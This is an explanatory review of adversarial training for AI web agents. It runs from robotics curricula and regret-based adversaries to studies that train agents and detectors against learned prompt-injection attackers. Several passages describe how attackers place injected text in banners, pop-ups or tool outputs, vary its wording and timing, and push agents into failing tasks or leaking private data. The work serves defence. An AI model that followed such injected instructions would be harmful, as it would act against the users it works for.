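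A standard algorithm computed the moves, and the policy had to carry them out with one hand. The best policy finished 60% of attempts on scrambles that needed 15 face rotations and 20% on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. On those, a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges completed an average of about two of the 43 required steps, one trained with automatic ranges completed about four, and the best policy completed about 27. The best policy also trained for much longer, so automatic ranges alone do not explain its lead.

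### Impossible cases and regret

An adversary rewarded each time the agent fails can easily succeed by making the task impossible. It can wall off the goal in a maze or remove the basket button from a shop page. The agent then fails whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Pinto and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the adversary's strength, but a suitable limit is hard to set for a web page, where deleting one button can make the task impossible.

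Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) found a more general solution in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the adversary for the difference between their scores:

regret(μ) = J_μ(π₂) − J_μ(π₁)

Here π₁ is the policy engineers want to train, and π₂ is the second agent's policy. This resembles the sim-to-real gap as Chen, Hu and colleagues define it, except that a trained agent replaces the best possible policy. The table uses invented success rates to show how the two rewards differ.

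| Maze | First agent succeeds | Second agent succeeds | First agent's failure rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Long but solvable | 20% | 70% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Almost empty | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for failures would wall off the goal, while one rewarded for regret would choose the long maze, because the second agent has shown that this maze can be solved. As the first agent catches up with the second, the adversary has to find something harder. In the experiments, agents trained with the regret reward solved some complex new mazes that agents almost never solved when trained on random mazes or against an adversary rewarded only for failures.

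Regret is a flawed reward for security training because an injection that fools both agents has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by proposing it. Two agents built from the same base model could easily share such a weakness. A page generator can check more directly whether a task is possible, because it has the correct result. It could replay a correct sequence of actions on the attacked page, as Wu and colleagues did on their unattacked sites, and discard the page if the sequence no longer worked. The adversary could then be rewarded for every failure on the remaining pages without being rewarded for making tasks impossible.

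### A curriculum and an adversary in a simulated web

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) combines a curriculum with an adversary to train a web agent. The agent trains in a world model, a language model that simulates the web by predicting the next page from the pages so far and the agent's action. It represents pages as accessibility trees, which omit fonts and colours. The agent is Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and a larger model judges whether each attempt completed the task. The world model and the judge stay fixed during training.

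In the first stage, the curriculum, another copy of the small model, writes tasks, each with a goal and a starting page. The agent tries each task several times, and the curriculum earns

q(p) = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

where p is the share of attempts that the judge accepts. A task solved in three of six attempts earns 1, one solved in five of six earns ⅓, and one solved every time earns nothing. A separate check removes tasks that the agent never solves, and a penalty discourages repetition.

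The reward favours medium difficulty because the agent's training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a task if all the attempts succeed or all fail. With six independent attempts, this happens 3% of the time for a task that the agent solves half the time, and 74% of the time for one that it solves 95% of the time. Even with a curriculum, much of the training may be wasted. In the first update of one recorded run, 178 of 300 groups contained only attempts with the same result.

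In the second stage, the curriculum stops learning but continues to write tasks, and an adversary starts to train. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts tasks without an attack, and the software saves the runs.
2. The adversary sees a task's goal and starting page, and proposes an injection and the step at which it should appear.
3. The software replays each saved run up to that step, asks the world model to add the injection to the next page, and lets the agent continue.
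4. The adversary earns a reward for a "success flip", a run that the judge accepted without the injection and rejects with it.

Suppose the judge accepted five of six saved runs. If the injection appears and three of those five now fail, the adversary receives a reward of 3/5, minus any penalty for repetition. The sixth run doesn't count because the agent had already failed without the injection. The agent then trains on a mixture designed to contain about half new attacks, a quarter attacks from earlier rounds and a quarter tasks without attacks.

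The success flip resembles regret, but it compares the agent with itself on the unattacked page. In PAIRED, the second agent faces the same maze as the first, so its success proves that the maze can be solved. A successful run on a clean page doesn't prove that the task is still possible after the attack. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that their world model sometimes removes controls the task needs when it adds an injection, and that they did not check for this. Some of the adversary's rewards may therefore have come from pages where the task was impossible.

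### Results on 150 tasks

The test has 150 form-filling tasks, such as choosing the cheapest product that meets several conditions or correcting a billing record. The tasks come from ten templates, and 50 are close variants of eight parent tasks. Every page includes two fields that must stay unchanged and two forbidden buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all". During the attacked tests, an adversary watches the agent and can request one injection per attempt.

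The table shows the share of tasks that the judge accepted. The learned adversaries are the three versions saved during training. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger model that was not used in training.

| Training | No attack | Learned adversaries | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| Curriculum stage only | 79.33% | 54.34% | Not tested |
| Adversarial stage only | 76.67% | 57.04% | Not tested |
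| Both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

Training raised completion in all three conditions, so the agent did not become safer by refusing to work. The improvement against Kimi-K3 is the most convincing, because the agent had trained on attacks from the learned adversaries. The agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks when Kimi-K3 could add a single injection.

The attacker only had to prevent the agent from finishing the task, so an agent that became confused and ran out of steps would count the same as one that pressed "Reset all". Hashmi and colleagues did not measure how often the agent followed injected instructions, so attack success rates cannot be derived from these figures.

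The learned adversaries also rarely got their exact text onto the page. They requested an injection in 66–81% of attempts, but the text they specified appeared verbatim in fewer than 0.5%, compared with 72–81% for Kimi-K3. The world model may have paraphrased the weaker adversaries' requests or changed the page in other ways, since attempts with a request failed more often than those without. Part of the difference between 48% and 23% for the untrained agent could therefore come from Kimi-K3's greater success at getting its text onto the page.

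### How much the varied tasks contributed

The curriculum stage contained no injections, yet it raised completion under the learned adversaries from 48.07% to 54.34%, which is two-thirds of the whole improvement. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that training on altered inputs helped with failed tool calls, even though their training included none.

Much of this gain may come from the agent getting better at the tasks in general, since an agent that fills in forms better will finish more of them with or without an attack. During the curriculum stage, completion rose by 4.4 percentage points without attacks and by 6.3 under attack, so the gap shrank by only about two points.

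When Hashmi and colleagues left out the curriculum stage, the final agent scored 4.67 points lower without attacks but only 0.44 lower under attack, a difference much smaller than the variation between test runs. Under attack, the curriculum stage alone improved on the untrained agent by 6.3 points and the adversarial stage alone by 9.0, but the two together improved on it by only 9.4. The stages evidently taught overlapping skills, which is plausible because the adversarial stage also gives the agent practice in filling in forms.

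Dividing an agent's completion rate under attack by its rate without an attack gives a rough measure of how much of its ability it keeps. The untrained agent kept 64%, compared with 69% after only the curriculum stage, 71% after both stages, and 74% after only the adversarial stage. These figures suggest that the attacks did more to improve resistance and the varied tasks did more to improve competence. Hashmi and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

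The agent that skipped the curriculum stage still trained on varied tasks, because an untrained copy of the curriculum supplied newly written ones. It missed the earlier practice and the tasks chosen to match its ability, so its results don't show that variety is unnecessary. Testing the effect of variety would require training against the adversary on a small, fixed set of tasks.

The results against Kimi-K3 have a similar gap. The agent reached 29.67% after the first adversarial round, and two more rounds added only about one point. Hashmi and colleagues say the gain came in the first round. But they did not test the agent against Kimi-K3 between the curriculum and adversarial stages, so some or all of the gain may have come from the curriculum.

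All these comparisons use one training run per version. Repeated tests show how much the same agent's results vary, but a second training run could produce a different agent. The version without the curriculum stage also received less computing time, and nobody has tested whether more adversarial training would close the gap in competence.

### From the simulated web to a real browser

To test transfer, Hashmi and colleagues put the same 150 tasks on real HTML pages and ran the agents in the Chromium browser without attacks. A program checked whether the submitted form was exactly right. The untrained agent succeeded 25.56% of the time, and the agent that had completed the curriculum stage 44.44%. The share of correct field values rose from 52.50% to 73.24%. Much of the improvement came from submitting the form more often, since the share of attempts that never submitted one fell from 16.2%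 to 2.0%.

The agent had therefore learned something in the simulated web that was useful in a real browser, but its scores in the simulation overstated its ability. The program was stricter than the judge, so a fair estimate of the sim-to-real gap must use the same judge in both settings. The judge accepted 74.9% of the untrained agent's attempts in the world model and 31.1% in the browser, a gap of about 44 points. After the curriculum stage, the figures were 79.3% and 49.8%, a gap of about 30 points. The world model accepted some badly formed actions that the browser rejected, and it could display values that the agent had never entered.

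The strict check also showed that the agents had not learned to choose the cheapest item meeting several conditions. No agent submitted a correct form for these tasks in the browser, although the judge had accepted answers on 40–58% of the same tasks in the world model. A reward based on such judgements can teach an agent to produce answers that merely look right.

Hashmi and colleagues never ran the final agent or any attacks in a browser, so it is unknown whether the agent's resistance to injections transfers. The simulated injections may differ from real ones in ways that matter, because the world model softens or drops requests that seem implausible for a web page, while an attacker who controls a real page can include them unchanged. Robotics teams would not regard a policy as transferred after testing it only in calm conditions. Testing in harsher conditions here would mean putting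 injections on the HTML pages and running both agents again.

### Random variation beside a learned attacker

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to combining broad random variation with a learned attacker. They train a separate detector that checks pages on the agent's behalf. Its main training set has about 177,000 examples from 709 real web addresses and ten imitation platforms, such as email and social media services. On the real pages, software randomly chooses one of seven kinds of element, including banners, pop-ups and footers, to hold the inserted text. The text can be in the page's code, the screenshot or both. Harmless passages go into the same kinds of element, so the kind of element is a poor clue to whether the text is harmful.

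The detector then trains against an attacker on a separate set of pages. The attacker rewrites the injected text after each failure, but the kind of element and its location are chosen at random beforehand and stay fixed for each example. After the final round, almost no attacks passed the detector within five attempts, the limit used in training. Within ten attempts, 3.1–5.6% of the test cases had a successful attack.

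*Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much more control. The attacker chooses which element to attack, where to place the new content relative to it, and the content's code and styling. Because the screenshot and the accessibility tree come from the same page, both change. The agent and the attacker are the same model with different prompts, and they train together on MiniWob++, a collection of small web tasks. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent reveals private data. If the task fails without a leak, both lose a point, so the attacker gains nothing by making the page unusable.

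On 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a more realistic benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 41.2% to 21.4%. Training against a fixed set of automated attacks reduced it to 30.9%. The learned attacker seems to have helped, but each figure has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. On held-out MiniWob++ tasks the difference was smaller but more certain, with attack success rates of 10.8% for the learned attacker and 14.6% for the fixed set. The method also included two stages of supervised training before the agent and attacker began to compete. The final agent completed only 10.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, up from 6.2%, so its lower attack success rate is weak evidence of how a competent agent would behave.

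A learned attacker can reduce the variety of attacks used in training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from experiments on a method called RETA, with agents that read text returned by software tools. In a pilot study, an attacker rewarded only for success settled on two templates. Training on its attacks raised the success rate of one unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The average success rate over five families still fell, from 33.3% to 19.6%, but two of the five were the templates the attacker had settled on.

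Their remedy is to give the attacker extra reward for new strategies. A language model summarizes how each injection tries to persuade the agent, and the reward is larger if earlier strategies do not explain it well. Over five phases of training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 20% to 25% without this extra reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend is more encouraging than the final result, because the two runs began at very different levels and ended only five points apart.

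The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained became more varied without any such reward, possibly because its opponent was learning too, so an attack that worked once soon stopped working. The attacker in the pilot study faced a fixed model and could keep using the same trick. But Liu and colleagues measured repeated wording in their main test of variety, and an attacker can word one strategy in many ways.

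OpenAI also uses a learned attacker. Its post on hardening ChatGPT Atlas describes a model that proposes an injection, tests it on a simulated copy of the browser agent, and revises it based on the response before using it. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks this model finds. The post does not compare this approach with random variation of the pages. According to Hashmi and colleagues, GPT-Red (2026) goes further by training the attacker and several defending models together.

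| Method | Model in training | What varies apart from the attacker's choices | What the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Separate detector | Site, kind of element, code or screenshot | Wording |
| Liu and colleagues | Web agent | Task, from a fixed collection | Element, placement, wording, styling |
| He and colleagues | Tool-using agent | Task, from a fixed collection | Wording |
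| Hashmi and colleagues | Web agent | Task, newly written | Wording and timing |

None of the main results from these four projects compares a learned attacker with broad random variation using equal resources. He and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of fixed and learned attacks. An agent trained only on fixed templates gave in to an adaptive attack in 20 of 40 cases, while one trained on the learned attacker's examples gave in to 7. Adding rewards for completing the user's task and for reasoning about it reduced the number to 3. But the fixed set had only a few templates, so it was a poor substitute for a generator that varies wording, position and layout. The learned attacker also needed its own stage of training.

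The attacker's search can add a lot of computing time. If the attacker proposes four injections for each task and the software tests each one on six saved runs, the agent completes 24 attacked runs without learning from any of them. A fair comparison would give an agent trained on random pages the same computing time for additional training, then test it and the agent trained against the attacker on a new attacker neither had met. Random variation might do better than expected while the agent still fails often, because many random pages would then lead to useful failures. Once failures become rare, the agent would learn nothing from most of the extra random pages, and the attacker's search would be easier to justify.
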